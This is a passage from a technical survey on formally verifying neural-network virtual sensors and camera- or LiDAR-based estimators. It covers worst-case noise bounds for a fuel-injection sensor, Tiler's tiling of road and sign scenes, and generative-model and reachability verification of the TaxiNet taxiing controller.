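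From the noise they observed, they assumed that each reading in the series could be wrong by up to 1 per cent, and the second sensor's reading by up to 0.1 per cent. These limits define a box B(x) around each recorded input x. If the network's output stays between ℓ and u everywhere in the box, and the true quantity is y, then

maximum of (NN(x′) − y)² over all x′ in B(x) ≤ max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²)

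because the possible output furthest from y lies at one end of the range. For example, if the true quantity is 0.50 and the output stays between 0.46 and 0.57, the error is at most 0.07, or 14 per cent of the true quantity.

This is a guarantee of correctness, since it compares the output with y. Yang and Rinard object that the right answer for such boxes is known only at the centre. Their objection has less force here because noise changes the reading but not the amount of fuel injected, so y remains the right answer for every noisy version of that reading. In the earlier notation, X consists of 1,000 recorded states, and N is the noise box.

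But the recordings may also contain noise. If a recorded value is 1 per cent too low and a later reading of an identical injection is 1 per cent too high, the two differ by 2 per cent. The later reading then falls outside the box around the recording, though a box twice as wide would contain it.

### An exact bound and a fast one

Wong and colleagues calculated the exact worst case in each box with a mixed-integer program, using binary variables for the ReLUs as before. This took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test readings, or about a second each. Training goes through 20,000 examples 1,000 times, so calculating the worst case exactly each time would take nearly eight months.

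For training, they used a faster bound based only on the relaxed problem, which is linear. Every linear maximisation problem has a *dual*, a minimisation problem in which each permitted solution gives an upper bound on the original maximum. A program can therefore get a bound by calculating a permitted solution from a formula, without searching for the best one.

For example, suppose a network's output is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s lies between −1 and 3. The true maximum is 1. In the relaxed problem, the first unit can be as large as 0.75(s + 1), and the second must be at least 0 and at least s − 1. This raises the maximum to 1.5, at s = 1. Choosing a dual solution means choosing one lower line k(s − 1) for the second unit, with k between 0 and 1. The best choice, k = 0.75, gives a bound of 1.5. With k = 0.5, the bound is 0.25s + 1.25, which reaches 2 at s = 3. This bound is twice the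 true maximum, but it is still valid and takes almost no computation.

This *dual bound* is a formula in the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it just as it reduces ordinary error. Wong and colleagues' robust training minimises the squared-error bound above, taking ℓ and u from the dual method.

### Random noise and the worst noise

The study measures error relative to the true quantity and averages it over the 1,000 test readings:

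| Training | As recorded | Random noise | Search for bad noise | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Robust for large injections | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

The search takes ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the error. On one test reading, it raised the standard network's error from 4 to 15 per cent with changes too small to look unusual on a plot of the series. On average, the error it found was within two percentage points of the exact worst case.

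Random noise raised the standard network's error by 2.15 percentage points, while the worst noise raised it by 39.02. This is partly because the random-noise figure is an average over 1,000 draws, but even the largest increase among those draws would probably have been far below 39.02 points. If an estimate is a weighted sum of 100 readings, with weights of equal size and independent errors that are equally likely to fall anywhere within their limits, most of the errors cancel. The average change in the estimate is then less than 5 per cent of the worst case, and the largest change in 1,000 draws is typically only about a fifth of it.

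Wong and colleagues concede that an injector's virtual sensor may never encounter worst-case noise. As with the aircraft gauge, independent errors would almost never reach the worst corner of the box. An engineer who is sure that the noise is independent may find a bound on typical error more useful. Levene and Harris (2026) propose such a measure in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. It suggests an upper limit on the mean squared error that holds with high probability, and it requires only the network's inputs and outputs.

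Real sensor errors often aren't independent, though. A miscalibrated sensor can shift a whole series by 1 per cent in the same direction. This shift would be the worst case if all the weights in the example had the same sign, but it would cancel completely if half were positive and half negative. The box covers both possibilities, so nobody has to predict which pattern will occur.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses the mean, variance and gradient of an output under Gaussian noise to calculate the most the average output could shift when the input moves by a given distance. This guarantees robustness but doesn't by itself show that the output is correct.

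### What the better bound costs

Robust training reduced the exact worst-case error from 45.63 to 16.51 per cent but raised the error on the recorded readings from 6.61 to 10.78 per cent, which illustrates the tension between accuracy and stability described earlier. Under random noise, the standard network was still more accurate, with an error of 8.76 per cent against 10.89 per cent for the robust network. Robust training is therefore worth the loss of accuracy only if harmful patterns of noise can occur, or if someone requires a guarantee.

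A less demanding option is to give up the guarantee where it matters least. Wong and colleagues cared most about large injections, between 0.6 and 1.0 on the normalised scale. They trained another network, targeted at this range, to minimise 0.8 times the ordinary error over all the data plus 0.2 times the robust error for large injections. In that range, its error was about 3 per cent on recorded readings and its average worst-case error was 10.69 per cent, compared with 2.7 and 17.78 per cent for the standard network. For the smallest fifth of the scale, the targeted network's average worst-case error was 107.48 per cent, compared with 34.52 per cent for the fully robust network.

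These percentages exaggerate the absolute errors for small injections. The standard network's average worst case was 125.43 per cent in the lowest fifth of the scale and 15.14 per cent in the highest. If 0.1 and 0.9 are typical quantities in those ranges, the absolute errors are similar, at roughly 0.13 and 0.14. An average over the whole scale therefore depends heavily on how many small injections the test set contains.

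Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still reports that training networks to have provable bounds significantly reduces their standard performance. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares two recent methods. One was on average 1.69 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images, but its certified accuracy was 3.52 points lower.

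*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) argues that researchers should compare such methods over the whole range of possible trade-offs. Even the four networks in the table illustrate why. The targeted network had lower recorded error and lower worst-case error than the standard one, so standard training was not the best choice even for someone who put accuracy first. The choice between the targeted network and the one trained with random noise depends on whether recorded or worst-case error matters more.

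Training against bad inputs can also raise the error both with and without faults. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested virtual sensors on nine datasets with ten kinds of sensor fault, such as drift and stuck readings, applied to one sensor at a time. Every model did worse than always guessing the average of the training data under at least one fault. All three protective training methods tested raised the error on clean data. In the heart-rate data, adversarial training, which uses the same kind of search as the table above, reduced the relative increase in error caused by faults. But the error rose from about 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute without faults, and the average error with faults rose from 12.5 to 15.4.

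### From 1,000 readings to the next one

According to the abstract of the Bosch study, the mean relative error is at most 16.5 per cent "under any sensor noise". But the proof covers only noise within the 1 and 0.1 per cent limits around 1,000 recorded readings. It does not cover an injection whose readings fall outside all of these ranges, even if they lie between two recordings that both have small error bounds.

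The figure is also an average of worst cases, so individual readings can be much worse. For the robust network, the average worst case in the lowest fifth of the scale was 34.52 per cent, so at least one test reading there had an error of at least that size. The targeted network's relative error for large injections can also exceed 10.69 per cent, the maximum given in the abstract, because its average worst case between 0.6 and 0.8 was 11.97 per cent.

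The largest of the 1,000 worst cases would have been more informative. If the test recordings were drawn independently from the conditions in which the engine will run, Zakrzewski's formula for random tests would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of future injections have a worst case above that value. This would combine a statistical claim about states with a proof about noise, which seems sensible when no forward model is available.

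Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, do report the largest worst-case error. Their network estimates voltages throughout a local power grid from a few precise meters. In a 34-node test grid with three meters, they allowed meter errors of up to 0.05 per cent in magnitude and 0.025 degrees in angle around each simulated operating condition. At every node they show, the solver found a larger error than ordinary testing had. They also calculated the smallest measurement error that could make a voltage estimate wrong by 1 per cent. At the most sensitive node, it was 0.82 per cent, about sixteen times the allowed magnitude error.

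One of their shortcuts weakens the proof. They fixed the binary variables for ReLUs that were always on or always off during training. If noise can switch one of these units, the solver's search excludes that noise, and the true worst case may exceed the solver's answer. Sidrane and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating limits for each unit.

### When the estimate changes the next reading

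A guarantee around recorded readings is hardest to rely on when a controller acts on the network's estimate, because the controller's actions affect later readings. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, simulated a system that reduces drag by blowing and sucking fluid through a wall to oppose the turbulence just above it. Their network estimated the fluid's velocity above the wall from friction measured at the wall. On recorded data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true velocity. Once the network controlled the flow, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control cycles and reached zero within fifteen to twenty.

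Small errors in the estimate had changed the flow, which then produced readings unlike those in the training data. Cavallazzi and colleagues removed the finest details from the network's output and retrained it on data from its own control loop. The system then reduced drag by 21.0 per cent, close to the 22.7 per cent it achieved with the true velocity. Verifying the network within boxes around the original recordings would not have revealed the problem, because most of the readings that caused it would have been outside the boxes.

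Evidence about stability often comes from samples too. *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that a learned observer is stable under certain conditions but checks those conditions only at sampled points. It describes the results as "not continuous-domain certificates" and suggests neural network verification as a next step.

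*Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* (Hilgert and Schwung, 2025) checks a stability condition for a whole control loop, made up of a linear boiler model, a controller with limited output and a virtual sensor. The sensor is a neural network with memory and three hidden units. The proof does not cover the multiplication of internal signals in standard networks of this type, so Hilgert and Schwung replaced it with a fixed weighting. This change hardly affected accuracy on a benchmark of jet-engine life. Within the solver's numerical tolerance, the proof shows that the modelled boiler settles to a steady state from any starting point, but not that this state is the right one. A virtual sensor that always read slightly high could leave the loop stable and hold the boiler at the wrong setting.

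## Position and distance from images whose geometry is known

Boxes around recorded readings leave gaps between the recordings, but a verifier can calculate boxes that leave no gaps if formulas describe the geometry of the scene. The forward model is a *renderer*, a program that computes the image a camera would take from a given position. Yang and Rinard's verification method, Tiler, cuts the set of states into small *tiles*. For each tile, it calculates a box that contains every image the states in the tile can produce, then bounds the network's output on that box.

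### A camera above a painted road

In the first case study, a camera looks at a straight, flat road with a centreline and two side lines. The state has two variables, the camera's sideways offset δ from the centreline and its angle θ to the road. One unit of length is about 5 cm. The offset can reach 40 units (2 m) and the angle 60 degrees in either direction. The side lines are 50 units from the centreline. The camera always stays 20 units above the road, and the lighting never changes.

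The renderer traces one ray through each of the 32 × 32 pixels. Rays in the upper half of the image meet a black sky. Rays in the lower half meet the road, and each pixel takes the brightness of the point its ray hits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bare road has a brightness of 0.3, the centreline 0.7 and the side lines 1. Brightness ramps between the road's value and the line's over a narrow band at the edge of each line.

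The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 small filters that are each applied across the whole image. These feed into a layer of 100 ReLUs, followed by two outputs, one for the offset and one for the angle. With standard padding at the image borders, the network has 6,244 ReLUs in total, compared with 108 in the aircraft fuel gauge. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 rendered images covering a slightly wider range of positions than they verified.

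### One tile in numbers

Let u be the sideways slope of a pixel's ray and v its downward slope, both relative to the direction in which the camera points. The ray then meets the road at a distance

x = δ + (20/v) · (u cos θ − sin θ)

from the centreline. Consider the tile with δ between 6 and 6.1 and θ between 0 and 0.1 degrees, and a pixel with u = −0.08 and v = 0.4. For this pixel,

x = δ − 4 cos θ − 50 sin θ

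so x ranges from 1.91 to 2.10 within the tile. These points lie on the edge of the centreline, where the brightness falls from 0.7 at x = 1 to 0.3 at x = 3. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the pixel's value therefore stays between about 122 and 132.

Tiler repeats this for all 1,024 pixels. Many of the ranges contain a single value, because the pixel shows only sky or bare road throughout the tile. Together the ranges form a box that contains every image from the tile. The box also contains impossible images, such as one in which a pixel has its value for δ = 6 and its neighbour has its value for δ = 6.1.

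A solver then finds the network's smallest and largest outputs on the box, using a mixed-integer program like those described earlier. Suppose the estimated offset ranges from 5.4 to 6.9. If the true value lies between l and u and the estimate between l′ and u′, the error is at most

max(u′ − l, u − l′) = max(6.9 − 6, 6.1 − 5.4) = 0.9

or about 4.5 cm. The largest such value over all tiles is the verified bound for the whole set of states.

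Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1 in this tile, because the formula uses only the two ranges, not which estimate belongs to which state. Sidrane and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the state, the reading and the estimate in one optimisation problem. But Tiler does not have to express the renderer as linear constraints. It needs only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which for this road can be found with a few evaluations of the formula above.

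### The worst errors on the road

With tiles measuring 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, the state space has 960,000 tiles. Each tile requires solving four optimisation problems, to find the minimum and maximum of each of the two outputs. Yang and Rinard solved all 3.84 million problems in about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per problem. The network is much larger than the fuel gauge's, but most of its ReLUs cannot switch within such a small tile and so need no binary variable.

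| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified bound, all states | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |
| Verified bound, best 99% of states | 2.65 units | 3.69° |

The sampled positions were 0.05 units and 0.05 degrees apart, giving about 3.8 million images. The true worst error in offset therefore lies between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or 46 to 63 cm. That is large for a road whose side lines are 2.5 m from the centre.

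Most of the error probably comes from the network. The images contain no noise, and two different positions within these limits almost always give different images, so the lowest achievable error should be close to zero. More training could then reduce the error.

Large errors are confined to a small part of the state space. The verified error in offset is below 2.65 units, or 13 cm, across 99 per cent of it. As with the fuel gauge, this percentage is a share of the states, not of the time in use.

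Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, but halving their sides quadruples the number of tiles. With tiles larger than 0.2 units, however, the total time rose again because many more ReLUs could switch within each tile. Yang and Rinard therefore also tried *adaptive tiling*, which starts with 0.2-unit tiles and splits a tile into four only if the solver cannot prove the required accuracy or runs for more than five seconds.

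Errors had to be below 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees. Adaptive tiling proved this for 99.7 per cent of the state space in 9.05 hours, and over 80 per cent of the space needed no splitting. Uniform tiles of 0.05 needed 45.5 hours to cover the same share, while uniform tiles of 0.2 covered only 85.2 per cent.

### A laser scanner in front of a sign

The second case study uses a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser beams. The scanner sends 32 × 32 beams towards a square, triangular or circular sign, and a network identifies the shape. The scanner's distance from the sign varies between 30 and 60 units, and its angle varies by up to 45 degrees either way. The network does not estimate the distance or the angle, but both are part of the state because they affect the readings, as roll and pitch do in the fuel gauge.

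Each tile has a single true shape, so the solver only has to show that this shape scores highest for every set of readings in the box. The tiles are narrower at short distances, where a step of the same size changes the readings more.

Every beam has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. Yang and Rinard widen each beam's range by five standard deviations, or 1.5 units, at both ends. All 1,024 noise values then stay within their limits with a probability of about 99.94 per cent, so for any state in a verified tile, the network identifies the shape correctly with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. With the three standard deviations used for the fuel gauge, the probability that all the noise values stay within their limits would be only 6 per cent.

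Yang and Rinard verified an ordinary network with real-valued weights and a *binarised* one, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units output 0 or 1. A solver for logical formulas can handle the binarised network much faster:

| Network | Tiles per shape | States verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | 5,400 | 96.9% | 4.8 hours |
| Real-valued | 21,600 | 98.6% | 9.9 hours |
| Real-valued | Adaptive | 98.6% | 2.1 hours |
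| Binarised | 5,400 | 96.3% | 35 seconds |
| Binarised | 21,600 | 98.3% | 3 minutes |
| Binarised | Adaptive | 98.3% | 35 seconds |

The real-valued network always recognises the triangle. In the tiles that failed for other shapes, some misclassified readings no longer resembled the true shape. These were in the box only because it is larger than the set of possible readings, and smaller tiles remove them. Other misclassified readings did resemble the true shape, which suggests that the network itself is unreliable there.

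### Flagging images that no state could produce

After the proof, a program can also use the boxes to check whether a new image lies in any of them. If it lies in none, no state in the specification could have produced it, and the proof does not apply to the network's estimate.

Searching all 960,000 boxes of the road example took 1.04 seconds per image on average. If the image comes from a permitted state, the verified bound guarantees that the true offset is within 12.66 units of the estimate and the true angle within 7.13 degrees, so the program can skip every tile outside those ranges. In the middle of the state space, this leaves about 4 per cent of the tiles. The search then took 0.04 seconds, a 26-fold speedup.

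Yang and Rinard tested the check on 500 ordinary images, 500 with random changes to every pixel, and 500 of a wider road with a double centreline, and it made no mistakes. This was guaranteed for the ordinary images, since the boxes contain every image the renderer can produce. The images with random changes were also an easy test, because the sky is always exactly black and one sky pixel a single grey level too bright puts an image outside every box.

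A real camera would therefore trigger the alarm constantly unless the boxes allowed for its noise. Wider boxes would contain more images that no permitted state could produce and would increase the error bounds.

An image can also pass the check even though the scene breaks the specification. Suppose the camera is 40 units above a road whose lines are twice as wide and twice as far apart. At an offset of 20, it takes the same image as the original camera at an offset of 10. A network that is perfect for the original road would output 10 instead of 20, and the image would pass the check.

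### Key points on a runway

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) studies a Boeing prototype that estimates an aircraft's *pose* (three position coordinates and three angles) during landing.

The prototype first uses a network to find 16 key points in the camera image: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The surveyed coordinates of these points are known in advance. A standard geometric algorithm, Perspective-n-Point, then calculates the pose from which the points would appear where the network found them.

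The network is a *U-Net*, a design that labels individual pixels. It has 75 layers, about 2 million trainable parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear elements. It takes a greyscale image reduced to 112 × 112 pixels and produces one map per key point. The pixel with the highest value in each map marks that point's position.

Kouvaros and colleagues took 20 images and allowed three kinds of change. A change could shift the brightness of the whole image by a single number, scale its contrast by a single number, or add white noise to each pixel separately. The verifier had three hours per problem to check whether all 16 key points would stay on exactly the same pixels as in the unchanged image.

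| Change | Limit | Unchanged | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

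If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one grey level of an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. The proofs for white noise then have no practical value, because they cover only changes hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a grey level. The counterexamples are more informative, because they show that changes of at most a quarter of a grey level moved at least one key point in 8 of the 20 images. As in the fuel injection study, random noise of that size would probably do much less harm than the worst pattern.

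The verifier handled changes in brightness and contrast much better than white noise, because one number describes the whole change, whereas white noise has 12,544 independent values. Restricting the noise to small areas around the key points also helped. With areas of size 2, all the images were stable against noise of up to 0.01, but with areas of size 64, none were.

These proofs establish robustness, not pose accuracy. The property compares the key points with the network's output for the unchanged image, so a key point that started on the wrong pixel could pass. A counterexample also does not show that the pose error is large, since moving a key point by one pixel is enough to violate the property.

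Even perfect detection would leave some error, because the network places each key point on a whole pixel. If the image spans 56 degrees, one pixel covers half a degree, or about 9 m at a distance of 1 km. A proof of pose accuracy would have to start from the aircraft's true pose, bound the images that pose can produce, and propagate those bounds through the network and the geometric algorithm.

### Pixel bounds that follow the state

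One way to improve the image bounds is to keep the link between the pixels and the state. In the tile worked through above, the pixel's value stayed between 122 and 132. With θ in degrees, a simple formula gives almost exactly the same pixel before rounding:

value ≈ 433.5 − 51δ + 44.5θ

When a verifier uses this formula for every pixel, neighbouring pixels have to change together, which rules out most of the impossible images in the box.

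*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates bounds of this form for scenes with several moving parts. The method divides the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describes how each one rotates and shifts as the state changes. An existing tool, DeepG, finds linear lower and upper bounds for every pixel of every object. The method then combines the objects into one image, accounting for objects that hide others, and carries the bounds through the network.

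The networks that Estornell and colleagues studied choose control actions and do not estimate the state, so the result is a set that contains every state the system can reach in the next few steps. They tested this on three standard simulations: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and a double pendulum. The bounds remained useful for several steps but became looser with each one.

An earlier approach, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), divides a robot's workspace into regions. Within each region, a linear formula gives the LiDAR readings for every position, so the sensor does not need to be approximated. Both approaches depend on an explicit description of the scene. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits simulations and would need further guarantees in the real world. Learned image generators can replace the description,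 but they may fail to produce some images that a real camera would take.

### Many pixels, few state variables

The number of tiles depends on the state, not on the size of the image. With a higher-resolution camera above the road, there would still be 960,000 tiles, but each would have more pixel ranges to calculate. In tests by Estornell and colleagues, bounding an image of the double pendulum took 2.3 seconds at 10 × 10 pixels and 26 seconds at 100 × 100, about 11 times as long for 100 times as many pixels. A larger image usually also needs a larger network, which slows the solver.

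Noise does not add tiles either, so the LiDAR study could include 1,024 noise variables while dividing only distance, angle and shape into tiles.

Adding another state variable greatly increases the computing time, for the same reason as in Zakrzewski's grids. If the camera's height above the road could also vary, and Tiler divided it into 100 intervals, there would be 96 million tiles. At the same speed, the 15-hour calculation would take about two months. If the camera could also pitch and roll, with 100 intervals each, it would take about 1,700 years. Adaptive tiling would save much of that time where the network is accurate.

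A landing aircraft's pose has six variables. Dividing each into only 20 intervals would produce 64 million tiles, which would take two years to verify at one second per tile. For the Boeing network, verification of a single image often did not finish within three hours.

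## An aircraft that steers by camera while taxiing

Tiler can verify the road camera because a formula gives the brightness of every pixel for each position. No such formula exists for a photograph of a real runway, with its tyre marks, worn paint and changing light. Several research groups have studied this problem using TaxiNet, an experimental system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a runway.

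Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a small version of a camera-based taxiing system in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B photographs the runway while the aircraft taxies at 5 m/s. Software crops each image, converts it to greyscale, reduces it to 8 × 16 pixels and shifts its brightness so that the average pixel value is 0.5. From these 128 numbers, a network estimates the *crosstrack position* p, the distance from the centreline in metres, and the *heading error* θ, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees.

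A simple rule then sets the steering angle φ in degrees, where the hats mark estimates:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The runway ends 10 m from the centreline on either side. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays between those edges.

### How a wrong estimate moves the aircraft

The front and back wheels are 5 m apart, so at 5 m/s a steering angle of φ degrees turns the aircraft at about φ degrees per second. If the aircraft is 5 m to one side of the centreline and points straight ahead, correct estimates give a steering angle of −3.7 degrees. The aircraft then turns back towards the centreline at about 3.7 degrees per second.

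Now suppose the network always overstates p by 2 m. The aircraft settles on a straight path where p̂ is zero, which is 2 m to the other side of the centreline. A constant heading error also shifts the path. For each degree of heading error, the shift is 0.44/0.74, or about 0.59 m. Constant errors of size e_p and e_θ that act in the same direction therefore hold the aircraft about

e_p + 0.59 e_θ

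metres off the centreline. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a position estimate 1 m too high and a heading estimate 1.7 degrees too low leave the steering almost unchanged.

For small angles, and an aircraft that starts on the centreline, the worst sequence of time-varying errors moves the aircraft only about 1 per cent further than constant errors of the same size. Pushing the aircraft one way and then the other adds so little because this steering rule hardly overshoots.

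An estimate can therefore be wrong by several metres without endangering the aircraft, at least if the aircraft starts near the middle. Whether an error is acceptable depends on the whole loop of camera, estimator, steering and motion.

### A network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second network, the *generator*, to produce the image that the camera would take. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two *latent variables*, which stand for whatever else changes the image, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They trained it as part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which another network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones and the generator is trained to make that task harder.

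The training set contained 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Because most verification tools need plain ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the generator's images. They also tried training the small network directly against the second network, but it learned to produce only views between two dashes. GANs often fail this way, reproducing a small part of the training data very well and ignoring the rest.

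The generator's output has the same form as the estimator's input, so the two can be joined into a single network:

(p̂, θ̂) = NN(G(p, θ, w₁, w₂))

In the terms used for the fuel gauge, G is a learned forward model, and the latent variables w₁ and w₂ take the place of noise. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and an engineer can easily state limits for all four. Katz and colleagues used the joined network to bound the steering angle. With a different objective, the same calculation would give a verified bound on the error in p or θ.

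### Following every possible path

Katz and colleagues divided the states into a 128 × 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles across all states in the cell and all permitted latent variables. They then used the equations of motion to calculate a range of positions and headings for the next step, and counted every cell that overlapped this range as a possible successor. If no chain of successors leads from a cell to the edge of the runway, every state in that cell is safe.

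The method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any crosstrack position if its heading error is reasonably small. It neither proved nor disproved safety for cells near a runway edge in which the aircraft points outwards. Many of these are probably unsafe. An aircraft 9 m off the centreline and heading 20 degrees outwards would cross the edge in less than a second, even with perfect estimates.

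Katz and colleagues also calculated every state the aircraft could reach over time, starting from all positions on the runway with headings within 10 degrees of straight. After 16 seconds, this set had shrunk to a small region near the centreline and stopped changing, so the aircraft stays on the runway and returns to the middle.

These sets are larger than they need to be. Suppose a cell covers positions from 3.00 to 3.17 m and headings from 2.00 to 2.47 degrees, and the estimates are perfect. The steering angle then lies between −3.43 and −3.10 degrees. Holding that angle for one second changes the heading by about the same amount. Adding the two ranges puts the new heading between −1.43 and −0.63 degrees. But this combines the lowest heading with the strongest steering, which occurs at the highest heading. Using the same state for both heading and steering gives a range of −1.23 to −0.84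 degrees, about half as wide. Expanding the result to whole cells adds more states at every step.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced both effects. It added the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier keeps each state together with its own steering, and chained several steps into one larger network before rounding. With the earlier method, the region in which the aircraft finally settles was 2.75 times as large.

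The same approach works for a car that brakes for an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another decides how hard to brake. Cai and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells but could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) decided all 10,000 with the same generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

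Akinwande and colleagues decided 8,175 cells in a colour version of the problem, but only after replacing the distance estimator with one that was easier to verify. The replacement's average error was 0.384 m, compared with 0.166 m for the original. An engineer who needs a proof may therefore end up with the less accurate estimator.

### Images the generator cannot make

The proof for TaxiNet covers only the images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues state this limit, and Cai and colleagues write that safety with the generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world". If rubber marks hide part of the centreline and the generator never produces such marks, the proof does not cover the network's response to them.

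Images that no camera would take are less of a problem because, as with any overapproximation, extra cases cannot make a proof invalid. Katz and colleagues found strange images when the latent variables were close to their limits of −1 and 1. They restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed these images from the proof, along with any realistic ones outside that range.

Katz and colleagues measured what the generator misses by searching for the generated image closest to each training image. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The fraction of training images within a chosen distance of some generated image measures how much of the data the generator covers. This measure can reveal a poor generator, such as the one that drew only the gaps between dashes. But it compares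 the generator with simulated images from the same 200 m of runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

A small distance between a real image and a generated one also does not guarantee similar estimates. One could address this by verifying the estimator on all images within a certain distance of the generated ones. Katz and colleagues suggest adding such disturbances to the generated images in future work. Someone would still have to show that every real image lies within that distance of a generated one.

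Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a simpler image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. A theorem that covers a range of light levels is easier to interpret than one that covers −0.8 to 0.8 in an abstract variable, which does not correspond to any particular conditions. For TaxiNet, their model also reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately, with a typical pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the GAN copy of the same size. They had no real camera images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera.

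### From error limits to a safety verdict

Another way to verify the loop is to leave out the images and start from limits on the estimation error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats each estimate as the true value plus an error that can vary freely within fixed limits, and checks whether any sequence of such errors could steer the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

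The calculation runs backwards in time. At the final moment, the safety margin of a state x is its distance from the nearest edge, 10 − |p|. One short step earlier, it is

V(x) = min(10 − |p|, smallest V that any permitted error can lead to)

where the second term uses the margins already calculated for the next moment. Repeating this back to the start gives, for every state, the smallest margin that the worst errors could produce. If it is positive, the aircraft stays on the runway whatever the errors do. If it is negative, the calculation also provides a sequence of errors that causes the failure.

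*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version of this method. For TaxiNet's steering rule, the worst error is always at one of the error's limits, so the program need not search for it. The calculation took at most two seconds on a grid with 101 points for each of three state variables (position across the runway, position along it, and heading). The result is exact except for the grid's numerical error.

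The error limits came from simulated test images. Lin and colleagues chose limits wide enough to contain a given fraction of the observed errors, then increased that fraction. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, they proved safety for fractions up to 0.9968. At 0.997, the worst errors within the limits could take the aircraft off the runway.

Under the rule for constant errors, the aircraft reaches the edge when e_p + 0.59 e_θ is about 10 m, so the weighted sum of these limits must be roughly 10 m where the verdict changes. A position error of 4 m and a heading error of 10 degrees would be enough. A few test images in a thousand evidently produce errors about that large. In a set of 10,000 images, the difference between 0.9968 and 0.997 would be only two images, so the verdict depends heavily on a few rare errors.

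The fraction 0.9968 is the share of single images, not of whole runs, for which the error stays within the limits. If the camera takes ten images a second and their errors are independent, a 20-second run has about a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one error outside the limits. This figure overstates the danger, because a single bad estimate affects the steering for only a tenth of a second. But bad estimates may well come in groups, since successive images show almost the same stretch of runway. The verification shows only that the aircraft is safe if every error stays within the limits.

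The method can also help choose the steering rule. Lin and colleagues tried other values for the two gains, which are 0.74 and 0.44 in the original rule, and found pairs that kept the aircraft safe at 0.997. The aircraft overcorrected when it responded very strongly to position, and a very strong response to heading let it drift sideways while the estimated heading looked correct. The drift follows from the formula above, since doubling the heading gain doubles the shift to 1.18 m per degree.

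As with the fuel gauge, random simulation was a poor substitute for a worst-case calculation. Lin and colleagues' second example was a rover driving between obstacles. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, but from many states no run ended in a collision even though the worst errors would cause one.

### Checking the steering at every step

All these proofs are finished before the aircraft moves. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead runs a verifier during operation and overrides the steering when necessary. It is meant to protect against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to a small amount ε.

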